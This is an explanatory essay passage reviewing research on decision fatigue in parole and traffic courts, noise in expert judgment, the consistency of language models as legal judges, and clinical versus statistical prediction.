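*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct follow-up, and Levav and Avnaim are authors of both studies. The team collected new case files by hand from the Israeli parole system for 2005, 2006 and 2008. After exclusions, the data contained 804 parole rulings from 82 days. The share of prisoners who won parole fell from about 60% for the first cases after a break to around 30% for the last, roughly half the original drop. Elsewhere, Meier and colleagues put the advantage of an early hearing at up to 20 percentage points.

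The new analysis attributes its smaller effect partly to keeping the full range of cases, whereas the 2011 graph left out the last 5%. Glöckner's simulations had shown that this trimming exaggerates a decline. The 2011 study also counted postponements as rejections, while the new analysis excludes 779 cases that the board put off for administrative reasons.

Meier and colleagues had better information about lawyers than the first study did. The decline remained when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and accounted for the lawyers' experience. Eleven other recorded characteristics did not differ systematically between early and late cases. Meier and colleagues also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little sign that the pattern arose mainly because judges aimed for a certain session length.

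This is reasonably good evidence that something real happened in these hearings, but it depends on the case order being arbitrary, and accounts of how the order was set differ. In 2011 the researchers said it followed the attorneys' arrival. Their critics heard that the board grouped cases by prison and left unrepresented prisoners until last. The new paper relies on officials who said the Israel Prison Service set the order randomly, with some disruption from late vans and traffic. A replication by a team with no stake in the first result, using a court with a documented lottery, would be more informative than further adjustments to this data.

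The new study mainly examines reoffending. If the order of cases is arbitrary, prisoners heard early and late differ only in their chance of release, so that must explain any later difference in how many return to prison. On this assumption, Meier and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. That would make the harsh rulings late in the session the mistaken ones, at least for prisoners whose cases could have gone either way. Without such evidence, an order effect shows that judges are inconsistent but not which rulings are wrong, so it cannot serve as an error rate.

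Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) also reanalysed the original data and, according to Meier and colleagues, reproduced the main pattern but found that it did not entirely fit their model of judges who drift towards the default of refusing. A judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant the next request.

Evidence from other courts is mixed. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) examines traffic cases from 2019 and 2020 in Pulaski County, Arkansas. At an arraignment, the first hearing, a driver enters a plea and the judge may dismiss a charge immediately. A typical arraignment that the researchers watched took about a minute. Other things being equal, the dismissal rate fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end, or about 3 percentage points an hour.

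They found no such decline in trials, which last an hour or two, and no effect on the size of fines. They had predicted the difference between arraignments and trials, because quick decisions with low stakes leave more room for shortcuts. The stakes are lower at arraignment because a driver whose charge survives can still contest it at trial. But the trial result is not strong evidence that no decline exists there, because only 1,793 of the 16,513 charges that reached any hearing went to trial, and a smaller sample can miss a modest effect. The lack of an effect on fines is clearer evidence against their theory, because they had expected tired judges to impose the maximum as the least demanding choice.

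Case order is again the weak point. Lawyers and the chief clerk told Hemrajani and Hobert that it was random, but the judge took cases in the order clerks had processed them. If clerks process drivers as they arrive, punctual drivers go first, and they may differ from latecomers in ways that matter to a judge. The researchers also say they cannot identify the cause. Judges might have a rough quota of dismissals in mind, or feel after a run of dismissals that the next driver is probably guilty.

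In asylum courts, the pattern may run the other way. *Best to Be Last* (Plonsky, Steiner and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four mechanisms, each with different predictions, by which the order of cases could affect decisions. Meier and colleagues report that the asylum judges in that study decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. This shows that order can influence judges without fatigue, for example if they compare each applicant with the one before. It doesn't refute decision fatigue in a parole court with 20 or 30 cases, because five cases may be too few to tire anyone.

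### Ego depletion and decision fatigue

Danziger and colleagues drew their explanation from research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and hard choices use up a limited mental resource, which rest or food restores. The theory had a large experimental literature behind it in 2011, but it has since done badly in larger and more careful tests. Glöckner cites a 2013 reanalysis by Carter and McCullough, who corrected the literature for publication bias and estimated *d* at between −0.10 and 0.25. In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and their collaborators published a preregistered replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants. They found a *d* of 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero.

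In a parole court, a *d* of 0.04 would lower a success rate of 65% to about 63%, and a *d* of 0.25, the top of the corrected range, would lower it to about 54%. As Glöckner allows, a long morning of parole hearings may well be more draining than a laboratory task, but it would need to be many times more draining to produce the drop in either Israeli data set.

Decision fatigue is a broader hypothesis than ego depletion and could be true even if ego depletion is not. It holds that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse or more automatic, whatever the cause. For example, thinking might become more unpleasant as the day goes on, so that people do less of it, even if no mental resource runs out.

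Most of the research on this broader hypothesis is now in medicine. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, screened 14,740 records and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers found a statistically significant effect of decision fatigue in 45% of the tests for it. If the effect did not exist and researchers reported every test honestly, the figure should be about 5%, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But selective publication and flexible analysis can both raise the figure, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Maier and colleagues also complain that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it badly.

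The vagueness matters because almost any change over a working day can be interpreted as fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) lists findings that others have attributed to it. Doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day, and recommend surgery more conservatively as they work through their patient list. Healthcare staff who assess how urgently patients need care, for example by telephone, rate cases as more urgent the longer they have worked since a break. Each result is somewhat plausible in hindsight, but few researchers had predicted the direction of the change. A tired nurse might end a phone call early to save effort, or take longer because thinking has become slow. A researcher who accepts either as a sign of fatigue will almost always find it. Patients also differ by time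 of day, so a change in decisions during the afternoon may reflect who comes in then.

Andersson and colleagues designed a test to avoid these problems, using calls to a Swedish medical advice line where specialised nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. They first explored 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons. Then they submitted their plan as a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the method before the researchers know the results. In it, they predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent.

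One comparison used the hours when shifts overlap, when some nurses have worked since the morning and others have just begun. The service assigns calls among them essentially at random. The other compared ratings before and after breaks in intense runs of calls. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

This is probably the best test of decision fatigue in the field, and its break comparison is similar to the parole study's. But it covers only one job and two measures of fatigue. Andersson and colleagues do not rule out an effect that is weaker or appears only in some settings, but they seriously doubt that decision fatigue is a general feature of decisions made in sequence.

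### A different kind of strain

People can decide differently under pressure even if a long run of decisions has little effect. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied doctors in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, over two years from mid-2017. They measured a doctor's cognitive load as the predicted demands of the doctor's *other* patients, based on what was known on arrival, such as vital signs and the main complaint. Patients arrived unpredictably, and the department assigned them to doctors more or less at random, so the researchers could compare how the same doctor handled similar patients at busy and quiet times.

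Doctors were 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their workload was in the heaviest tenth than when it was in the lightest. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who admits 20% of patients at the lightest workloads would admit about 26% at the heaviest. Busy doctors also ordered more tests but chose them less carefully. From the lightest fifth of workloads to the heaviest, orders for the 25 most common tests rose by 19%, while orders for rarer tests fell by 16%.

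Handel and colleagues interpret this as doctors replacing thought with action and being cautious. The additional patients the doctors admitted were healthier than their usual admissions, and the rate of return to hospital within 30 days did not change. Medication orders, which need less thought, did not change with load either. This suggests that the results are not just an effect of crowding in the department.

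None of this confirms decision fatigue in the parole study's sense. The main measure is a doctor's current workload, which could peak in the first hour of a shift. The busy doctors also did more for each patient, while the tired judge in Danziger and colleagues' account does as little as possible. A hospital could reduce the strain on doctors by spreading demanding patients more evenly among those on duty, which lowered both testing and admissions in the researchers' calculations.

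### How large an order effect is left

To make the court results easier to compare, the table converts each drop to *d* with the formula Glöckner used. It also includes the ego-depletion estimate from the 23 laboratories as it would apply to a parole court.

| Evidence | Favourable at start | Favourable at end | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues, as usually quoted | 65% | 5% | 2.0 |
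| Danziger and colleagues, first 80% of each session | 65% | about 20% | 1.1 |
| Meier and colleagues | 60% | about 30% | 0.7 |
| Hemrajani and Hobert, arraignments | 30% | 18% | 0.4 |
| Ego depletion in 23 laboratories, applied to parole | 65% | 63% | 0.04 |

The two lower court figures are large enough to matter to a prisoner or a driver, and neither is absurdly large, as a *d* of 2 is. They may still be too high, because they include any effects of hidden case sorting or of judges watching the clock. A reasonable estimate is that in some courts with short hearings, being heard late in the session lowers the chance of a favourable ruling by 10 to 30 percentage points. Researchers still disagree about whether the judge's state of mind contributes to this drop, and no one has shown that hunger does.

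## Noise: what disagreement between experts shows

Two prisoners with identical records can get different parole decisions because one is heard later in the session, or just because they come before different judges. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is about this kind of unwanted variation. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says he had studied bias all his life before he saw how much insurance underwriters differed on the same case, and how little anyone knew about it.

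If experts contradict one another, some of them must be wrong, which makes their disagreement attractive evidence for the argument from human error. A computer can be more consistent than the experts without being more accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

### The noise equation

The book's central formula is

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between each judgment and the right answer. It equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their spread. Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial", since it is elementary statistics, but also extremely important.

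Suppose judges give sentences that are 2 years too long on average, with noise of 4 years. Their mean squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. A computer rule always gives the same sentence for the same facts, but its sentences are 5 years too long.

| Who sets the sentence | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| The rule | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Average of two judges | 2 | 2.8 | 12 |
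| Average of four judges | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Switching to the rule removes all the noise but makes the prison sentences less accurate. The rule would be more accurate than a single judge only if its bias were below about 4.5 years. Averaging the sentences of several judges is more accurate than using the rule or a single judge, provided that the judges decide independently.

A noise audit gives the same cases to several experts and measures how much their answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, compares judgments to shots at a target. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, and another's cluster somewhere else. From the back of the target, you could see how tight each cluster was, but not which team had hit the bull's-eye. An audit of the invented courts would likewise detect the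 judges' noise of 4 but miss the rule's bias of 5, so the rule would look better than the judges although it is worse.

The book divides noise into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across all bank robberies. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two judges might be equally severe overall, but one might be harder on fraud and the other on drugs. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

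### What the audits found

In the underwriters' audit, executives at an insurance company wrote up realistic cases, and underwriters priced them independently. For each pair of underwriters who priced the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by the average of the two. Executives expected a result of about 10%. The median was 55%, which is the gap between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700. The median for claims adjusters at the same company was 43%.

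These figures come only from the authors' own accounts. The company is anonymous and the data are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how typical the cases were. The audit also had no correct premium to compare the quotes with.

The sentencing experiments are better documented. Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge published theirs in 1974 through the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Fifty federal judges in and around New York received identical reports on 20 defendants. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison.

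Kevin Clancy and colleagues published a larger experiment in 1981, in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. *Noise* uses the results to separate the types of noise. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the standard deviation between judges on the same case was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise each contributed 2.4 years. (They combine as squares, so 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4².) Each judge saw each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes any occasion noise.

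To measure occasion noise, researchers have to give people the same case twice. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 72 fingerprint examiners to each compare 25 pairs of prints that they had already judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that two prints didn't match. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

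Ulery and colleagues knew which prints came from the same finger, so they could also tell which decisions were wrong. In the first round, the examiners had made four false matches on these pairs. They repeated none of those, but they repeated 30% of their false exclusions. A second look would therefore have caught all of the false matches, the mistakes most likely to convict an innocent person, though four is a very small number.

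### From disagreement to error

When a question has one right answer, disagreement shows error, and the equation gives the minimum size of that error. If two fingerprint examiners reach opposite conclusions about the same prints, at least one is wrong. If judges' sentences for the same case have a standard deviation of 3.4 years, their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at least 3.4 years, even if they have no bias.

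It is less clear that a prison sentence has a right answer. *Noise* acknowledges that its equation does not apply to what it calls evaluative judgments, because they have no agreed true value from which to measure error. It objects to noise in sentencing mainly because it is unfair for a defendant's years in prison to depend on which judge happens to be assigned. That is a good reason to want less noise, but it makes 3.4 years a measure of unequal treatment, so subtracting an AI system's error from it compares two different things.

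Another problem is that written cases leave out much of what a judge would see in court, and judges may fill the gaps with different assumptions about the defendant. The book's answer is that real cases also contain more irrelevant detail, which could make real sentences noisier than the experimental ones.

Court records allow a rough check on the 1981 experiment. Where courts assign cases at random, differences between judges' average sentences mostly reflect the judges rather than their cases. A 1999 study by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this to estimate that two typical federal judges differed by about 17% in average sentence length in 1986 and 1987. In the experiment, level noise of 2.4 years implies that two randomly chosen judges would differ by about 2.7 years on average, or 39% of the average sentence. The experiment may therefore have exaggerated differences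 in severity. The comparison is inexact because the court study compared judges working in the same place and many real defendants had made plea deals. The court study also could not detect pattern noise, which matters just as much to a defendant.

Some variation is also intended. A legislature that allows anything from probation to 20 years for an offence wants judges to respond to circumstances it could not list. It presumably does not want two judges to respond differently to the *same* circumstances, but this will happen more often when it gives them more discretion.

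Congress tried to reduce the variation with a 1984 law that created sentencing guidelines. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the difference in sentence length between two typical judges fell from 17% to 11% in the early years of the guidelines. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang reported in 2014 that differences between judges had since doubled.

Critics thought the guidelines gave up too much for uniformity. Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes argued in *Fear of Judging* (1998) that the guidelines had replaced judgment with mechanical calculation. *Noise* anticipates this objection to its own proposals, along with the worries that rules invite gaming and freeze a society's values. It replies that a bad way of reducing noise is a reason to find a better one. Its remedies include averaging independent opinions and having people assess each aspect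 of a case separately before reaching an overall view. These answer the charge that the book seeks to abolish judgment. A hospital or court could also adopt most of these remedies without AI, which weakens the use of the book as a case for AI.

### Whether AI is free of noise

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model often gives different answers to the same inputs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had a model summarise each case, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides, then asked three other models 20 times which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

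Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only different weightings of the arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this inconsistency to the conduct of Judge James Shull, whom Virginia's Supreme Court removed from the bench for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

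The percentages make the models look less consistent than they are, because a question counts as unstable if even one answer in 20 differs. With a 19-to-1 split, two runs would disagree only about one time in ten, and GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions with splits close to that. There is also no human figure for comparison, because nobody has asked the judges who divided on these cases the same question 20 times.

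Newer models vary widely in how consistent their judgments are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models grade chatbots' answers ten times under identical settings. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Gemini's flips mostly averaged out over hundreds of items, so they hardly affected its overall ranking of the chatbots, but such averaging would not help a defendant, who has only one case.

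Small changes in wording can also change a model's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), researchers added informal language and other surface changes to the text that models were judging. A single type of change flipped about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, while informal wording flipped about 12% of a Llama model's. Verdicts on legal questions can be far more sensitive to wording. The law professor Jonathan Choi reworded five contested legal questions 2,000 times each. According to a recalculation in *Generative Gap Filling*, GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on at most 3% of the rewordings for two questions, 2% to 9% for a third, and 28% to 52% for the other two.

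*Generative Gap Filling* adds that people are no steadier than models, and says that Choi's models varied less than his human respondents, but the figures in its footnotes are closer to a tie. On questions about the ordinary meaning of words, a typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the three models were 19.7 to 24.1 points from it. This distance is also a poor measure of noise, because a model that gave the same unusual answer every time would still be far from the average.

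A fair comparison between AI and human judges has to match the types of noise. Running one model repeatedly is like asking one judge the same question on different days, while comparing several models is like comparing several judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model grading answers at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, but different models agreed with one another only 76% of the time. The 76% is the right figure to compare with agreement between human graders, which was 81% in one earlier study and 66% in another.

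The best evidence that AI is less noisy than people comes from giving both the same cases. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's.

If every court used the same model, differences between judges would disappear, but the model's bias would affect every defendant. In the earlier example, the judges had bias 2 and noise 4. If all of that noise were level noise, a ministry that picked one judge at random to decide every case would get perfectly consistent sentences. The expected squared error would still be 20, because that judge's severity would become the bias of the whole system. Picking one model does no better unless there is separate evidence that it is accurate.

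*Generative Gap Filling*, in its main experiment, hid a term that the parties to a contract had negotiated and asked people and models to predict it. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%, and different models kept giving the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still beat every human group on the unusual terms, but no one could have told from the models' agreement with one another that they were so much less reliable there.

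Changing the model can change the decisions. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) varied the order of incriminating and exonerating evidence in simplified criminal cases. The order affected GPT-4o's judgments of guilt more than GPT-5.2's. This improvement is welcome, but it means identical defendants could get different results before and after an upgrade. It may also be impossible to rerun the old model. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn during the study.

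### Posner and Saran's experiments

Even a perfectly consistent model might be a bad judge, depending on what judges are for. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The four versions of the appeal varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed.

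The human baseline here comes from a small original experiment. Spamann and Kloehn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016) tested 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31), or about eight for each version. A study of that size can detect only very large effects and is likely to exaggerate any that it finds. In a later preregistered experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. The cases were different, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it is a reason not to treat judges' susceptibility to sympathy as established.

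The car-accident case depended on which state's law applied. Some judges had to use a traditional rule, which applies the law of the place of the injury. Others had to use a looser standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary that Lutzi (2023) published for them, Klerman and Spamann report that decisions were less predictable than expected, even under the clear traditional rule. Judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to decide as the traditional rule would have required.

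Posner and Saran have since also given this case to language models. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the models applied the law with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

Whether this makes the models better judges depends on how judges should decide cases, which legal theorists have long disputed. Formalists hold that a judge's job is to apply the rules to the facts, so sympathy for a defendant is a source of error and the models outperform the judges. Legal realists hold that judges have always drawn on fairness, experience and likely consequences as well, and that the rules alone often don't settle a case. On that view, a judge who departs from a rule may have seen that following it would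 be unjust, and a model that never departs from it is defective. Posner said in the lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

Even on the realist view, a judge who misreads the facts or accidentally applies the wrong state's law has made a mistake. The scoring in the second experiment cannot fully separate such mistakes from deliberate choices, because it counts any departure from the law as an error. It is therefore more convincing for the traditional rule, which leaves judges little room for choice, than for the "most significant relationship" standard, which leaves them much more.

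Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the models rigidly apply whichever standard they are given, not just the law. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while the people in the experiments balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat more flexible, but they remained far more rigid than the people.

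## Clinical versus mechanical prediction

A noise audit measures how much experts disagree, but checking who was right requires a known outcome. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with what later happened, usually testing a simple formula alongside them. In his short book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl brought this work together to examine whether an expert or a fixed rule makes better predictions from the same information about a person.

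In clinical prediction, a person combines the information by judgment. The term covers parole officers and loan managers as well as doctors. In mechanical prediction, an equation, table or scoring rule combines the information, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Earlier writers call this actuarial or statistical prediction.

This literature provides some of the best evidence for the argument from human error, because researchers had people and rules predict the outcomes of the same cases, then checked both against what happened. But most of the rules were simple, such as adding up 20 facts from a file.

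### Combining information and collecting it

Meehl's question concerns only the last step of a prediction, combining the facts. Someone first has to collect them, often through an interview or an examination, and that may take skill that no formula can supply. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics confuse the two steps. A formula can use test scores, but it can also use a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", once someone has turned the note into a number. A psychologist can also form an impression from a page of test scores.

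In 1941, a researcher named Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman chose the weights from earlier research and did not fit them to the 343 patients whose outcomes the scale was used to predict. It predicted the right one of five outcomes for 81% of these patients, compared with 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Many of the items were judgments that psychiatrists make every day, but adding them up worked much better than forming an overall impression.

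Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The broken leg is decisive, but it is too rare for anyone to have included it in a formula based on past cinema trips.

Experts may see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling a formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases they overrule. Suppose a rule makes predictions about 1,000 people and gets 800 right. An expert finds 20 real exceptions among the 200 mistakes and corrects them, which raises the total to 820. But the expert also sees exceptions in 80 other cases, where the rule is right about as often as usual. Reversing those 80 predictions fixes about 15 errors and creates 65 new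 ones, so the total falls to 770, below the 800 the rule gets right on its own.

Some risk tools let assessors change the score when they think a case is exceptional. In a 2009 review of tools for predicting sexual reoffending, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found only a few studies of such changes, but in all of them the adjusted scores predicted less accurately than the original ones.

### From 20 studies to 136

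Meehl's book covered about 20 comparisons. The formula roughly matched or beat the experts in all but one, and Grove and Meehl say the exception should have counted as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

In 1989 Meehl returned to the question in the journal *Science* with two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They said that a fair comparison must give both sides the same data and test the formula on new cases (cross-validation). A formula fitted to one group of patients partly fits chance patterns in that group, so testing it on the same group overstates its accuracy. They counted nearly 100 social science studies that guarded against this well enough, and in virtually all of them the formula equalled or beat the experts.

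One of their main examples was Lewis Goldberg's research on telling psychosis from neurosis with a personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule added three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cutoff. It was right about 70% of the time, while 29 judges averaged 62% and the best reached 67%. Judges who then practised on 300 more profiles, with the correct diagnosis on the back of each, were still less accurate than the rule.

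Another study compared a formula with clinicians at diagnosing brain damage from the same intelligence tests. The formula was right in 83% of new cases, compared with 58% to 63% for the clinicians. When the clinicians also saw the formula's result, their accuracy rose to between 68% and 75%, which was still lower than the formula's alone.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave several reasons for the formulas' success. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, and it weights each fact by how strongly it has predicted the outcome in the past. Experts often never learn how their cases turned out, and they may see a skewed sample. For example, a psychologist who examines only violent offenders can't discover that a trait they share is just as common in everyone else.

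The largest count is a meta-analysis that William Grove, David Zald and colleagues published in 2000, and which Grove and Meehl had summarised four years earlier. It included studies that met these conditions:

- The study appeared in English after 1920 and predicted something about health or human behaviour.
- It contained at least one prediction by human judgment and one by a mechanical procedure, for the same individuals.
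- Both sides had the same information, or one side had only part of what the other had.
- Clinicians could not improve their score by declining to predict the hard cases.
- The study reported how accurate each side was, and not just that the difference was insignificant.

The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for example, an equation predicted college grades from a student's high school record and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both of these, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

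The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons because many tested several groups of judges or several formulas. Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study as its result. A study with 50 comparisons therefore counted once, and an unusually good judge or formula could not determine its result.

To put all the results on one scale, they transformed each percentage. The difference between 70% and 60% correct becomes

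arcsin √0.70 − arcsin √0.60 ≈ 0.99 − 0.89 ≈ 0.1.

They counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a clear win and anything smaller as near equality. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so a smaller gap in points counts as a clear win when people are already accurate.

| People right | Rule right, for a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 95% |

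The rules were clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and clearly less accurate in 8. (The 1996 summary had 64, 64 and 8.) On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with the rules, and clinicians did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

The eight wins for clinicians may be luck. If the two methods were equally good, their mistakes were unrelated, and each study had 100 cases, chance alone would produce a clear win for the clinicians in about 8% of studies, or 11 of the 136. Chance could not plausibly produce 63 wins for the rules. Grove and Meehl looked for something that the eight studies that clinicians won had in common and found nothing obvious.

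The count is less decisive than it sounds, however. A study in which the rule scored 59% and the clinicians 50% would count as near equality, and so would the reverse. Results also varied widely between studies. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules clearly won in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Some of the formulas had not been validated on new cases, which tilts the comparison towards the formulas, although the clinicians' extra information tilts it the other way. None of the studies can be later than the mid-1990s, and some of the predictions are outdated. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, mention "diagnoses of homosexuality" among them.

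A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, looked only at mental health practitioners. It covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. For predictions of violence and crime, they were 17% more accurate, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. The gap was smaller when clinicians knew how common the outcome was among such patients (the base rate). Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked for more moderation on both sides.

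### Whether the experts had a fair test

The psychologist Robert Holt argued for decades, beginning in 1958, that these contests were unfair to clinicians. Researchers often asked clinicians to predict things outside their expertise, such as students' grades, without letting them study what the outcome depended on. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction. The formula, by contrast, usually came from data on people whose outcomes were already known. Holt thought a proper test would use "sophisticated" clinical prediction, in which clinicians first study the outcome, choose their measures to suit it and try out their judgments on earlier cases.

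Sarbin's counsellors had far more information than the equation, and Goldberg's judges had 300 practice cases, which partly answers the complaint. But practice with feedback can help people a good deal on other tasks. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. These amateurs were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. Viljoen and colleagues note that each participant made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 without the feedback, risk tools significantly outperformed people.

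Practising clinicians seldom get feedback on how their past cases turned out, so comparisons without it are a reasonable test of how well experts predict now, but a poor test of how well they could predict with feedback. A court or clinic that regularly gave its staff this feedback might close some of the gap without buying any software.

### Doctors and diagnostic rules

The rules have done less well against doctors in more recent medical research. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons from 31 studies of 13 medical conditions. Each study compared doctors' judgments with a diagnostic rule's results for the same patients, and used an objective test to determine who had the disease.

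In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed about the same proportion of cases, and in 9 of those the rule was a real improvement because it raised fewer false alarms. In 8 comparisons the rule missed more cases, and it raised fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. In the remaining 2 comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences came from where each side set its threshold for calling a patient ill. These thresholds could also explain part of the conflict with Grove's results. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a dangerous condition.

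| | Sent for tests | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 500 | 2 | 402 | 60% |
| Rule | 350 | 5 | 255 | 74% |

The rule is correct for a much higher percentage of patients than the doctors are, and Grove and colleagues would have counted this as a clear win for the rule. But following it would send home three more people with a dangerous condition, and many hospitals would prefer the doctors. The rule may be no better at telling who is ill. It may just flag fewer people, in which case the doctors could match it by ordering fewer tests.

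Using the AUC, or area under the curve, can remove the effect of thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions of patient outcomes with those of statistical models. The models had a median AUC of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the doctors.

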